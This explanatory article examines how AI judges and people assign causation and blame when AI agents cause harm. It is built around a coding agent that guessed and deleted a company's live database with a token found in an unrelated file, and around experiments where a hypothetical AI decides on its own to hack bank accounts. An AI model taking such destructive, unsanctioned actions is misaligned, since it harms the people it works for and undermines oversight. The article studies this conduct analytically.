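# How AI judges decide whether an agent caused a harm

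## A deleted database and the question of what caused it

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions with tools, such as running commands or editing files, to reach a goal. When an agent's work ends in damage, someone has to review the record to determine what caused it. Companies and researchers increasingly give part of that work to an AI judge, a language model that reads the record and gives a verdict on the agent's actions. The record, which researchers call a trajectory, contains the agent's actions in order, the results its tools returned and, if the developer kept it, the agent's written reasoning.

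The judge has to decide what brought about a particular outcome. Philosophers call this a question of actual causation, and it is much older than AI. "The faulty brakes caused this accident" is a claim about an actual cause, while "smoking causes lung cancer" is a general claim that a doctor can hold without knowing why any one patient fell ill. The claim about the brakes can be hard to settle even when nobody disputes the facts, because the rain and a drunk driver may have contributed too. A small software company called PocketOS ran into a problem of this kind in April 2026.

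### What happened at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday 24 April, Cursor, a commercial coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the company's staging environment, a test copy of the software where mistakes should not reach customers. The company's founder, Jer Crane, gave the fullest account of what followed in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a long post on X the next day.

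The agent ran into a credential mismatch, a problem with the login details it was using. It searched for an API token, a digital key that lets one program give commands to another, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains at Railway, the company that hosts its data. But the token also allowed every other operation that Railway makes available to programs, including deleting a volume, the block of storage that holds a database. The agent deleted a volume that held the live database. This took a single command, with no confirmation step, and was over in nine seconds by Crane's count.

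The backups were lost too, because wiping a volume on Railway deletes all its backups, a limitation that Railway's documentation already listed. The newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old, and on Saturday morning rental firms had no record of customers who came to collect cars. Farrant (2026) reports in *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds* that the outage lasted more than 30 hours and that by Monday Crane had confirmed the lost data had been recovered.

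Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by its engineer Mahmoud Abdelwahab, matches Crane's sequence of events and adds some facts missing from his post. Anyone who deleted the same volume from Railway's dashboard would have had 48 hours to undo it, but a delete command sent through the API ran immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API. It also kept disaster backups at another site, whether or not a customer had set up backups.

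The two sides disagree about the token. Crane wrote that every Railway token is in effect an all-access key. Abdelwahab answered that narrower ones existed, for a single workspace or project, but conceded that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the job required. None of the three kinds of token he describes limits its holder to one type of operation, so a narrower one might still have been able to delete a volume. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, put more emphasis on the agent. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, quotes him describing a "rogue customer AI" that held a fully permissioned token. Cooper also told ABC News that his team restored the backups within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane.

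When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had violated its rules. One rule it quoted forbids destructive git commands unless the user asks for them. Git is a program that tracks changes to code, and deleting a storage volume is not a git command, so it is debatable whether the agent broke that rule or only went against its evident purpose. The agent also quoted a much blunter rule against guessing, which it plainly broke if its own account is right.

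### The but-for test

The usual starting point in law is the but-for test, under which a factor is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. The table applies this test to the main factors in the two companies' accounts, once for the loss of the live database and once for the long outage.

| Factor | Suppose it had been otherwise | Needed for the deletion? | Needed for the long outage? |
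|---|---|---|---|
| Credential mismatch in staging | The agent has nothing to "fix" | Yes | Yes |
| The agent's delete command | No request reaches Railway | Yes | Yes |
| Token in a file the agent could read | The agent has no key, unless it finds another | Probably | Probably |
| The token's power to delete volumes | Railway's API refuses the request | Yes | Yes |
| Immediate deletion through the API | PocketOS has 48 hours to undo the command | Yes, for a deletion nobody could undo | Yes |
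| Backups that vanish with the volume | The database still goes, but a recent copy remains | No | Yes |
| Delay before Railway restored the data | The database still goes, and returns sooner | No | Yes, for its length |

A reviewer has to specify the outcome before asking what caused it, because the placement of the backups played no part in the deletion but a large part in the bad weekend that followed. For either outcome, the test yields a list of necessary factors. All of them count equally as causes, and nothing in the test marks one as *the* cause. The broken instruction doesn't get its own row because it is the same act as the agent's delete command, described in terms of a rule.

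Hardly anyone who argued about the incident stopped at listing the contributing factors. Crane presented it as a failure of Cursor, Railway and backup design. Cooper named the customer's AI and token. Many people online sided against Crane, according to Baba Aissa's (2026) French report, *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* ("It's entirely this guy's fault"). These people could agree on every fact in the table, but they differ in causal selection, the picking of one or a few contributing factors as "the" cause. Psychologists have found that broken rules strongly influence which factors people pick.

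### Cause, responsibility, blame and liability

Part of the disagreement comes from treating four questions as one. Under the but-for test, causation is a yes-or-no question. Causal responsibility is the degree to which a factor contributed. Blame is moral criticism, so it depends on what someone knew or should have known and what else they could have done. Liability is a legal duty to answer for the harm, and a contract or statute can assign it to a party whom nobody blames.

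Whoever saved the token in that file very probably was a but-for cause of the deletion. How much blame that person deserves depends on whether they could have known what the token allowed, and Crane maintains that Railway's token-creation page gave no warning. Whether PocketOS owes its customers money is a separate question that depends on their contracts. The agent's command was just as much a cause, but Cursor's software cannot be made to pay. In *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, the consultant Markus Brinsa (2026) distinguishes instructions from access: the agent broke its written rules but never exceeded the access that people had given it. A finding that "the agent caused it" therefore does not settle who must pay.

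### What an AI judge has to work with

An AI judge reviewing this case would receive the agent's trajectory as text: its instructions and task, each command with its details and result, and perhaps the model's reasoning between steps. It would also receive a prompt that sets the question, such as whether the agent caused a harm and at which step. The judge would typically return a label or score, the step or party it identifies as responsible, and a few sentences of justification.

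For PocketOS, such a record would presumably show the search for a token, the delete command and Railway's response. It would leave out the 48-hour delay in the dashboard, the choice of tokens Railway offered and the copies at another site, unless the agent had looked them up. By its own account, the agent had not read the relevant documentation. The last two rows of the table are outside the trajectory. This seems likely to push a judge towards blaming the agent, because the record contains little besides the agent's actions.

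The agent's apology could also mislead the judge. If the log continues past the deletion, the judge will find what looks like a full confession. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cautions that such systems generate text from patterns in their training data and the current conversation, and that earlier studies found agents writing to appease the user. An angry customer had just asked this agent to explain itself. The confession may well be accurate about the guess, but the agent wrote it after the event, so a judge should give it less weight than the commands it ran.

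Two public trackers that gather press reports have published automated verdicts on the incident. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, includes AI-generated reasoning that the agent's autonomous decision "caused direct harm" to the company and its customers. In the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469*, a machine classification gives the main cause as "AI" and the intent as "Unintentional". The cause field records which entity is *presented* as the main cause, so it may reflect the headlines more than the deletion. Neither verdict is false by the but-for test, but both select the AI as the cause without giving a reason for passing over the token.

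### When either of two causes would have been enough

The but-for test, which has so far counted too many things as causes, can also miss some. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) uses a stock example from philosophy. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle, so her throw fails the but-for test even though she obviously broke the bottle.

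The same thing could happen with an agent. Suppose a faulty cleanup script at PocketOS had been due to delete the same volume one minute after the agent did. The database would have been lost either way, so by the but-for test the agent's command would no longer count as a cause of the loss.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a repair in 2001, which Halpern simplified in the 2015 paper. The idea is to hold some of the other facts at their actual values, change the candidate cause, and see whether the outcome changes. This requires writing the story as variables and equations. ST and BT stand for Suzy's and Billy's throws, SH and BH for their rocks hitting the intact bottle, and BS for the bottle shattering. Each variable is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

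- SH = ST (Suzy's rock hits if she throws)
- BH = BT ∧ ¬SH (Billy's rock hits if he throws and Suzy's has not hit)
- BS = SH ∨ BH (the bottle shatters if either rock hits)

In the actual story, both children throw but only Suzy's rock hits, so SH is 1 and BH is 0. If we hold BH at 0 and change ST to 0, neither rock hits and the bottle survives, so Suzy's throw is a cause. If we instead change BT to 0, Suzy's rock still hits no matter which other variables we hold at their actual values, so Billy's throw is not a cause. Similarly, if we hold fixed the fact that the cleanup script never deleted an intact volume and remove the agent's command, the database survives, so the command is a cause.

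In Halpern's notation, M is the model (the variables and equations), u is the background situation, and φ is the outcome. X = x is an actual cause of φ when these conditions hold:

1. X = x and φ both actually happened.
2. There is a set of other variables W, with actual values w, and some alternative value x′ for the candidate, such that (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ. In words: set the candidate to x′, keep W as it was, and the outcome does not occur.
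3. X contains nothing superfluous. Without this condition, dropping a lit cigarette *and sneezing* could count as the cause of a fire.

If W is empty, condition 2 is the but-for test. Every factor that passed that test therefore passes the new one, and the PocketOS list gets no shorter.

The result depends a good deal on which variables the model includes. With only ST, BT and BS, Suzy and Billy are interchangeable, and the definition cannot tell them apart unless someone knows to add the hits. Trajectories don't come with their variables marked, so an AI judge using this definition would have to build the model itself, and another judge could build a different one. Halpern writes that he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is the "right" one, and he defends his by how it handles examples.

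Holding facts at their actual values settles a race like Suzy and Billy's, but it does less for a tie. Suppose an arsonist drops a match in a dry forest as lightning strikes, and either would have burned it down. On the 2015 definition the match and the lightning together are the cause, and each on its own is only "part of a cause". The original 2001 version is more permissive, since it lets one *change* the other factor as well as hold it. Imagine the lightning away, and the match makes all the difference; imagine the match away, and the lightning does. Each then counts as a cause in its own right. (A further condition in that version keeps Billy's throw out.)

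### Putting a number on responsibility

In *Responsibility and Blame*, Hana Chockler and Halpern turned the permissive version into a measure of responsibility. A candidate's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on the candidate. Anything that is not a cause gets 0.

In a hypothetical system, three automated reviewers vote on each risky action an agent proposes, and an action needs two approvals to go ahead. All three approve a deletion. If reviewer A had voted no, the deletion would still have passed by two votes to one, so A's approval was not a cause under the but-for test. The same is true of B's and C's, so under this test no reviewer's approval caused the deletion. In Chockler and Halpern's measure, k is the number of other votes that must change before A's vote becomes decisive. Changing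 B's vote is enough, because only A and C then approve, so k = 1 and A's degree of responsibility is 1/2. B and C each have the same degree of responsibility.

If the vote had been 2–1, either approver could have changed the outcome by switching, so k = 0 and each approver's degree of responsibility is 1. The dissenter's is 0. When there are n approvals and t are enough, k = n − t and each approver's degree is 1/(n − t + 1). In Chockler and Halpern's example of an election with eleven voters, each of the winner's supporters has degree 1/6 if the vote is 11–0 and degree 1 if it is 6–5.

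These numbers add up to 3/2 in the unanimous case and to 2 in the split one, so they are not shares and should not be used to divide a bill. A company might also be tempted to exploit the measure by adding reviewers who approve everything. With two more of them and the threshold still at two, each approver's degree drops from 1/2 to 1/4, although A, B and C have done nothing differently. The degree drops because the measure tracks redundancy. Chockler and Halpern suggest using it to check how well a system tolerates faults, since nothing else makes up for the failure of a component with degree 1.

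There is some evidence that people reason in a similar way. Tim Miller's review of the social-science literature, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), describes work by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which the measure was better than a simple counterfactual model at predicting how people assign responsibility within a group. The task was a triangle-counting game, so the result may not apply to a production database.

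Applied to PocketOS, the measure gets no further than the but-for test. Each factor necessary for the deletion was decisive as things stood, so k = 0 for all of them, and the agent's command and the token's power to delete both score 1. The measure distinguishes causes that had a substitute from causes that did not, and none of the deletion's causes had one.

Chockler and Halpern's definition of blame can separate these factors because it includes what the actor believed beforehand. The degree of blame is the expected degree of responsibility, which is the act's responsibility averaged over the situations the actor thought possible, weighted by the probability the actor gave to each. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner. One rifle has live bullets, and nobody knows which. The marksman who held it has responsibility 1 for the death and the other nine have 0, but if each man thought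 he had a one in ten chance of holding the live rifle, all ten have blame 1/10.

Suppose the PocketOS agent thought it 10% likely that the volume was shared with the live system. Its degree of blame for losing the live database would be 0.1. If it had checked the volume first, as it later wrote that it should have, that probability would have been close to 1, and so would its degree of blame. Chockler and Halpern discuss a doctor whose drug kills a patient with high blood pressure. The doctor's blame is 0 given what the doctor knew, but high given what a quick look at the literature and a blood-pressure test would have revealed. They leave the choice between these standards to the court. A judge of an agent faces the same choice with poorer evidence, because it can infer the agent's beliefs only from whatever reasoning the developer logged and an apology written after the data was gone.

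## The pen experiment: how broken rules change what people call the cause

In 2008, Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser published the best-known experiment on how people choose among several necessary causes. In their story, a receptionist in a philosophy department keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors are supposed to buy their own. In practice both groups take them, although the receptionist has emailed several reminders of the rule. One Monday morning, Professor Smith and an assistant each take a pen. Later that day, the receptionist needs to write down an important message and has no pens left.

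Knobe and Fraser asked readers how much they agreed with two statements, "Professor Smith caused the problem" and "The administrative assistant caused the problem". Readers agreed much more with the statement about the professor.

The but-for test doesn't explain why people picked the professor's act as the cause. Each person took one pen, and if either hadn't, the receptionist would still have had a pen. Chockler and Halpern's measure doesn't distinguish the two acts either, since both have degree of responsibility 1. It is also hard to argue that people picked the professor's act because it was rare, since professors in the story typically take pens too. The obvious remaining difference is that only the assistant had permission.

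Later experiments tested whether permission was what mattered. Phillips, Luguri and Knobe (2015) rewrote the story so that both groups could take pens and the receptionist's emails reminded everyone of this. Readers were significantly less inclined to say that the professor caused the problem. Roxborough and Cumby (2009) kept the original rule but reversed the habits, so that assistants never took pens and professors always did. This made the assistant's act the unusual one, but readers still tended to name the professor as the cause.

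People who disagree about what is permissible also tend to disagree about causes, as Cushman, Knobe and Sinnott-Armstrong (2008) found with stories about abortion and euthanasia. A similar effect may explain part of the PocketOS dispute. Readers who think no hosting company should issue such a powerful token will tend to name the token as the cause, while those who think no agent should guess before deleting something will tend to name the agent.

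Knobe and Fraser concluded that moral judgments "play a direct role" in producing causal ones. Knobe later claimed more broadly that moral considerations are part of "the fundamental competencies people use to make sense of the world". Danks, Rose and Machery (2013), in *Demoralizing causation*, object that nearly all the evidence comes from one kind of task, in which people read a short description and then say what caused an event. Seeing one billiard ball knock another away is fast and automatic, and they doubt that people could form a moral judgment in time to affect it. They also report experiments in which some kinds of causal thinking showed no moral influence. The narrower finding is enough for incident review, because a reviewer also reads a written account and then names a cause.

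### Unusual events

When an outcome depended on several factors, people tend to name the one that departed from a norm as the cause, a tendency psychologists call abnormal selection. The norm can be prescriptive (what should happen) or statistical (what usually happens). When a dropped match starts a forest fire, nobody says the oxygen in the air caused it, although the fire needed oxygen to burn. *Normality and actual causal strength* (Icard, Kominsky and Knobe, 2017) attributes this to how ordinary oxygen is. If people struck matches all the time and fires broke out only on the rare days when oxygen was present, the oxygen would look much more like the cause.

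How readily people call one factor the cause also depends on how normal the other factor was. In a study by Kominsky and colleagues (2015), Alex flips a coin and rolls two dice at the same time. To win, he needs heads and a high enough roll. In one version the roll must be greater than 2, which is nearly certain, and in the other it must be greater than 11, which is very unlikely. Alex gets heads and rolls a 12 in both versions. People were less inclined to say that he won because of the coin when he needed the unlikely roll, although the coin was just as necessary and just as likely to land heads. This effect, called supersession, disappeared when Kominsky and colleagues changed the rules so that either heads or a good roll was enough to win.

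The same study found both results with prescriptive norms. Suzy and Billy enter a room that has a motion detector. When the detector needs two people to go off, readers call Suzy less of a cause if Billy should not have been there. When one person is enough, Billy's breach does not change how much of a cause they consider Suzy.

Sytsma, Livengood and Rose (2012) dispute that statistical and prescriptive norms work in the same way. In *Two types of typicality*, they report a series of studies on the pen story and argue that the consensus about statistical norms is "badly mistaken". In their view, people who say that someone caused an outcome mostly mean that the person is responsible for it, and frequency alone is little guide to responsibility. The evidence that broken rules affect causal judgments is stronger than the evidence that rarity does.

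### A measure of causal strength

Icard and colleagues proposed a formula that produces all of these patterns. It starts from a guess about how people judge causes. Suppose C and A both happened and the outcome E followed. Someone judging whether C caused E repeatedly imagines variations on the story, and C happens in some of them but not in others.

- If C is absent from the imagined story, the person leaves A as it was and checks whether E disappears too. This tests whether C was necessary.
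- If C is present, the person lets A vary and checks whether E still happens. This tests whether C was sufficient.

The causal strength of C is the proportion of these checks that come out in its favour. If P(C) is the probability of imagining that C happens, then

strength(C) = P(not C) × necessity(C) + P(C) × sufficiency(C)

Icard and colleagues assume that people more readily imagine events that are common or proper, so P(C), unlike an ordinary frequency, goes down when C breaks a rule as well as when C is rare. In experiments they cite, people asked how a story might have gone differently tended to mention likely events and good ones. They leave open how the mind combines the two considerations.

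In the pen story both factors are necessary. If we remove C and leave A in place, the outcome always disappears, so necessity is 1. If we imagine C happening, the outcome follows only when A happens as well, so sufficiency is P(A). This gives

strength(C) = P(not C) + P(C)P(A)

If either factor would have been enough, the values are different. When we remove C, A still brings about the outcome, so necessity is 0. When C happens, the outcome follows whatever A does, so sufficiency is 1. The formula then shrinks to

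strength(C) = P(C)

As an illustration, let C be a forbidden act with P(C) = 0.1 and A a permitted one with P(A) = 0.9.

| | Both acts needed | Either act enough |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden act, C | 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 | 0.1 |
| Permitted act, A | 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 | 0.9 |

People call the forbidden act a cause much more than the permitted act when both acts were needed, and much less when either was enough. This happens because people who read that the professor broke the rules by taking a pen mostly imagine the professor not taking one, so they mostly run the necessity check. An act always passes that check if both acts were needed and always fails it if the other act was enough. People take a permitted act for granted, so they mostly run the sufficiency check on it, which it fails if both acts were needed and passes if either was enough.

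The formula for two necessary factors can also be written as 1 − P(C) × P(not A), so C loses strength only when someone imagines C happening without A. People can easily imagine this when C is routine and A is not, which explains supersession. In Alex's game, the coin has a probability of 1/2, and the roll he needs has a probability of 35/36 in the easy version and 1/36 in the hard one. The coin's strength therefore falls from about 0.99 in the easy version to 0.51 in the hard one, while the roll's strength rises from 0.51 to 0.99. If either heads or a good roll would have been enough, the coin's strength is 1/2 however hard the roll is, and supersession disappears, as it did in the experiment.

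Icard and colleagues found no existing measure of causal strength that reproduced more than two of the three patterns they started from, which were abnormal selection, supersession, and the absence of supersession when either factor is enough. One common measure subtracts the probability of the outcome without C from its probability given C. When C and another factor, A, are both necessary, the result is P(A). It is the same whether or not C was normal, so the measure cannot explain the pen result.

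Those three patterns were known before anyone wrote the formula down, so matching them is fairly weak evidence for it. The formula also predicts that breaking a rule makes someone *less* of a cause when either factor alone would have been enough. That prediction was new, and Icard and colleagues tested it.

### The reversal

Icard and colleagues used four stories about Billy and Suzy. In one, taken from Kominsky and colleagues' study, the two set off a motion detector. In the three new ones, they start a car, bring about a bridge collapse or delete information from a computer network. Suzy always behaves properly, and the versions of each story differ in whether Billy breaks a rule and whether the outcome requires both of them or just one. Each participant read one version and rated the statement that Billy caused the outcome from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). A second experiment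 used four new stories in which the event was improbable instead of forbidden. After excluding people who had misunderstood the story, the first experiment had 426 participants and the second had 370.

| Mean rating of the factor as a cause | Departed from the norm | Followed the norm |
|---|---|---|
| Broken rule, both factors needed | 5.61 | 3.37 |
| Broken rule, either factor enough | 3.25 | 4.18 |
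| Unlikely event, both factors needed | 5.58 | 4.58 |
| Unlikely event, either factor enough | 3.89 | 4.67 |

The ratings reverse as predicted with both kinds of norm, but with broken rules the reversal is less than half the size of the original effect (0.93 points against 2.24). The formula is meant to predict the direction of these differences, not exact values such as a mean rating of 3.25. Icard and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments don't show that people actually sample imagined scenarios in their heads. They also tested only simple structures with two causes and one outcome. For longer chains, someone would have to decide which other events to hold fixed, much as a user of Halpern's definition has to decide which variables to include.

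The reversal looks odd when applied to agents. Suppose the PocketOS agent and a routine cleanup script had sent their delete commands at the same instant, and either command alone would have wiped the volume. Going by these results, people would call the agent *less* of a cause if it had broken a rule than if it had had permission. An incident reviewer would presumably want to know about the breach whether or not the script would have done the same damage, and a rating of how far the agent "caused" the loss would partly hide it.

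### Who acted last

The order of events plays no part in the pen story, but an agent's trajectory and most accidents are sequences of events. Reuter, Kirfel and colleagues (2014) studied order and broken rules together in *The good, the bad, and the timely*. In their story, Alice and Zoe work for the same company. Nobody knows that the central computer sends an empty email to a non-existent address whenever two people are logged in at once. The researchers varied who logged in first, whether the result was neutral, good or bad, and whether Zoe broke a rule by logging in. This produced 18 versions of the story. Each participant read one version and was asked who caused the result. The 1,283 people who answered chose Alice, Zoe, both, neither or "not sure".

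When the two logged in at the same time, with a neutral result and no broken rule, 81.5% answered "both". When one logged in half an hour after the other, 39.5% answered "both" and 43.9% picked the later person alone. People do lean towards the last actor, but in this experiment nearly as many named both.

The broken rule had a much larger effect. In those versions, company policy reserved the mornings for Alice and the afternoons for Zoe, so that someone would always be free to answer the phone, but Zoe logged in during the morning anyway. When the two logged in together, 80.4% named Zoe as the sole cause. Even when Zoe logged in first and Alice completed the pair with a later login that the policy allowed, 62.7% still named Zoe alone and only 14.7% named Alice.

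The outcome also affected people's answers, though it is harder to explain why. In some versions, the double login deleted work emails with important customer information. When nobody had broken a rule and both had logged in together, changing the outcome from neutral to bad lowered the share who answered "both" from 81.5% to 48.6% and raised the share who answered "neither" from 11.1% to 43.2%. People seem reluctant to call someone the cause of a harm that nobody could have foreseen. A wish to blame cannot explain the change, because a separate group who rated blame gave Alice and Zoe scores close to zero for both neutral and bad outcomes. When Zoe had broken a rule, a bad outcome made no significant difference to whom people picked.

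Neither woman's login led to the other's. Earlier research suggests that when each event causes the next, as with falling dominoes, people tend to pick the first one as the cause. Much of an agent's trajectory has this form. At PocketOS, for example, the credential mismatch led to the search for a token, which led to the delete command. We therefore can't assume a preference for the last step in such a record based on the story of Alice and Zoe.

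### Outcomes that have not happened yet

Henne, O'Neill and colleagues (2021), in *Norms Affect Prospective Causal Judgments*, asked whether abnormal selection occurs without a completed harm, or even without a person involved. In their first experiment, 275 people watched short videos of two balls colliding near a forked tube. One ball was heading for a goal, and a paddle could block the tube. Before each video, the researchers stated a norm, such as that the balls are not supposed to collide or that the paddle is supposed to block the tube. The video stopped before the ball reached the goal, and viewers chose what *would* cause it to get there.

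Viewers chose the collision or the paddle as the cause more often when it broke the norm. The size of the effect varied a good deal. In one of the three set-ups, viewers picked the paddle most often even when the collision broke the norm. A later experiment indicated that this variation probably came from a preference for recent events. In a fourth experiment, changing how much the objects seemed to act on purpose did not alter the effect.

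Hardly anyone would want to punish a ball for a goal it has not yet reached, so these results are hard to explain with any theory that attributes the whole effect to blame. A defender of such a theory could reply that people anticipate blame or half-consciously treat moving objects as characters.

### Three explanations

Hitchcock and Knobe's explanation is that someone who reads about a broken rule imagines the person obeying it, notices that the outcome would not have happened, and so calls the breach the cause. Icard and colleagues' formula is one way of making this precise. Halpern and Hitchcock offer another in *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013), which adds a ranking of possible situations, from more to less normal, to the Halpern-Pearl definition. A factor is then a better cause if its absence prevents the outcome in a more normal situation. The professor's act is the better cause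 because without it only the assistant takes a pen, which is allowed, whereas without the assistant's act the professor still breaks the rule.

The pen story itself gives this explanation a good deal of support. According to *Cause and Burn*, Phillips, Luguri and Knobe found that readers' agreement that the professor caused the problem depended on whether they thought things would have gone differently if the professor had not taken a pen. The reversal and the ball experiments also fit the explanation, as does a study by Kominsky and Phillips (2019), in which people picked out malfunctioning objects as causes much as they picked out people who acted immorally.

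Mark Alicke's explanation is that people's ordinary idea of causation is purely factual, but they apply it badly. When they dislike what someone did, they want to blame that person, so they exaggerate the person's causal role to justify the blame. In his best-known experiment (1992), a speeding driver hits another car. Some readers learned that the driver was hurrying home to hide an anniversary present for his parents, and others that he was hurrying to hide a vial of cocaine from them. Readers judged the driver with the cocaine to be more of a cause of the crash, although the events on the road were the same. Justin Sytsma later found that readers also assumed this man was a worse driver. Driving ability does bear on who is responsible for a crash, so the experiment is weaker evidence of bias than it first appears.

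The psychologists Jana Samland and Michael Waldmann think the test question is ambiguous. "Did the professor cause the problem?" can mean either "Did the professor's act help bring the problem about?" or "Should the professor answer for it?" In the pen story the factual answer is obvious, so readers may assume the question is about accountability. In *How prescriptive norms influence causal inferences*, Samland and Waldmann compare this idea with the other two and look for cases where the theories predict different results. If Alicke is right, for instance, people should give rule-breakers higher estimates of causal strength. If people only select differently among causes, their beliefs about what influenced what should stay the same.

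What an actor knew matters a good deal for accountability, but Kirfel and Lagnado, in *Statistical norm effects in causal cognition*, call it an often neglected factor in this research. Kirfel and Phillips later found that people do not treat someone who breaks a rule unknowingly as more of a cause than someone who obeys it. We would expect this from Samland and Waldmann's account, and from the reluctance to name anyone when a double login unexpectedly deletes customer emails. But the finding doesn't settle whether that account is right, because Kirfel and Phillips explain it differently. They argue that a breach the actor did not know about seems less abnormal, so readers are less likely to imagine what would have happened without it.

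The reversal is the main difficulty for both Alicke's account and Samland and Waldmann's. Billy is no less blameworthy or accountable for breaking a rule when Suzy's act would have been enough on its own, yet people call him less of a cause than if he had followed the rule.

### Rules that have nothing to do with the harm

A good way to tell the explanations apart is to have someone break a rule that is irrelevant to the harm. A rule can be irrelevant because it concerns something else or because obeying it would not have changed the outcome. The policy Zoe broke was about telephones, not emails, but if she had obeyed it, she would not have logged in and the computer would have sent nothing. People who imagine her following the policy also imagine a different outcome, so the relevant-alternatives explanation can account for the 80.4% who named her alone. A harder case for this explanation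 is one where someone breaks a rule they could have obeyed without changing the outcome.

Güver and Kneer (2025), in *Causation, Norms, and Cognitive Bias*, built such cases. Mark is smoking at a music festival when Lauren, who runs the stage effects, launches coloured powder over the crowd. Nobody there knows that the powder can burn. It meets Mark's cigarette, catches fire and injures several people. One group of participants read this story with no mention of any rule. A second read that the festival had banned smoking. A third read that it had banned going topless, and that Mark came in his underwear. A fourth read that the organisers had asked everybody to wear a green cap for a world-record attempt, and that Mark agreed but then changed his mind, and the attempt failed.

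After exclusions, 195 people rated how much Mark caused the injuries. Ratings exceeded those of the group that read about no rule by 1.01 standard deviations for the smoking ban, 0.63 for the dress code and 0.45 for the green cap. Blame rose by similar amounts. Participants did not think Mark was any more likely to have known about or wanted the injuries, so assumptions about his state of mind do not explain the difference.

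Güver and Kneer then showed a new group of 287 people two versions on the same page, one with a rule and one without. The smoking ban still raised the causal ratings, by 0.70 standard deviations. For the dress code and the cap, the difference was close to zero. More than 70% of people gave the two men identical ratings for the dress code, and more than 80% did for the cap. Güver and Kneer take this to mean that people don't think such rules should count, and that the original effect was a bias. Pressure to be consistent when seeing both versions at once would not easily explain the result, because it would apply to the smoking ban too, and the ban kept most of its effect.

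The table sets the three explanations against what the experiments found when someone broke a rule.

| Explanation | Obeying the rule would have prevented the outcome | Obeying it would have changed nothing | Either person's act was enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant alternatives | More of a cause | No difference | Less of a cause |
| Blame-driven bias | More of a cause | More of a cause | More of a cause, or no difference |
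| Two meanings of "cause" | More, if readers hold the person accountable | More, if readers hold the person accountable | More of a cause, or no difference |
| What people did | More of a cause | More of a cause, but no difference side by side | Less of a cause |

None of the explanations fits every column. The relevant-alternatives explanation fails on the green cap, and the other two fail on the reversal. Samland and Waldmann's view is also hard to refute with irrelevant rules, because they don't say which rules *ought* to affect accountability. Sytsma's stricter responsibility view is that "cause" ordinarily includes a judgment of responsibility and that people apply the word correctly, so a rule unconnected to the harm should make no difference. Güver and Kneer designed their experiments mainly to test this view.

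Most plausibly, more than one process is at work, as Icard and colleagues allow. In their data, a broken rule had less effect in the story about starting a car, the only one with a good outcome, and they suggest that people may not like to credit a wrongdoer with something good. Defenders of relevant alternatives could also try to explain the festival case by saying that someone who reads that Mark ignored the dress code might imagine a more obedient Mark in general, one who perhaps does not smoke in a crowd. That seems far-fetched for the green cap. The cap result is also the least certain of the three, with a p-value of 0.034 and only about 50 people in each group, and Mark did let the organisers down in that version. But Güver and Kneer found the same pattern with a different story.

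The PocketOS record contains both a rule against guessing and a rule against destructive git commands. An agent that obeyed the first would have checked what the volume held before deleting it, but it could have obeyed the second and still wiped the database. Güver and Kneer's results suggest that people who see the git rule may call the agent more of a cause than people who don't. A company could check its reviewers for this effect by asking them to rate two copies of the same trajectory, one with the git rule and one without.

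## The bank-hacking experiments: how people judge a chain that contains an AI

The pen experiment and its successors used stories about people, apart from a few about balls and paddles. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five experiments in which one of the actors is an AI. In each, a man called Henry Brown talks to a powerful AI system that millions of people use, and the conversation ends with the theft of millions of dollars from accounts at the fictional Zonda National Bank.

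People in the UK and US took part online. Each read one version of the story and rated every party from 0 to 100 on four questions: how far it caused the outcome, how much blame it deserved, how well it could have foreseen the outcome, and how likely the outcome would have been without it. The last question turns the but-for test into a scale, on which a low number means the party was needed for the outcome. Participants rated each party separately, so the ratings don't have to add up to 100.

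### Who chose the crime

In Study 1, 50 people read that Henry asked the AI to "generate money quickly". He said nothing about banks or breaking the law. The AI considered various options and decided on its own to hack bank accounts. Participants rated the AI as more of a cause than Henry (a mean of 80.4 versus 42.2). They also blamed the AI more (78.4 versus 45.0) and thought it was better able to foresee the losses (67.9 versus 38.1).

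Henry's request triggered the hack, so by the but-for test he is as much a cause as the AI. But participants rated the hack as more likely without Henry (38.3 on average) than without the AI (16.1). Some may have thought that another of the AI's millions of users would have made a similar request.

Study 2 divided about 160 people among three versions that varied who made the decisions. In one, Henry told the AI to make money by hacking into accounts at the bank, and it obeyed. In another, he made the same harmless request as in Study 1. In the third, he only mentioned that he wanted money for a political campaign. The AI then decided that having money would increase its own influence, and hacked the accounts to get it.

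| What happened | Henry as cause | AI as cause | Blame for Henry | Blame for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Henry ordered the hack | 82.0 | 62.2 | 86.8 | 47.5 |
| Henry asked for money, AI chose to hack | 50.9 | 79.5 | 49.7 | 73.8 |
| AI chose both the goal and the hack | 48.0 | 78.1 | 49.4 | 73.2 |

When Henry ordered the hack, participants rated him 20 points higher than the AI as a cause, even though the AI did the hacking. They thought the hack was about as unlikely without Henry (24.0) as without the AI (21.8), so the gap does not come from a belief that Henry was more necessary. They also distinguished somewhat between cause and blame, rating the obedient AI about 15 points higher on cause than on blame.

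The second and third versions produced almost the same ratings, even though the AI decided more and Henry did less in the third. Henry still got 48.0 for telling a chatbot about his political ambitions, which is a little surprising.

### Swapping the roles

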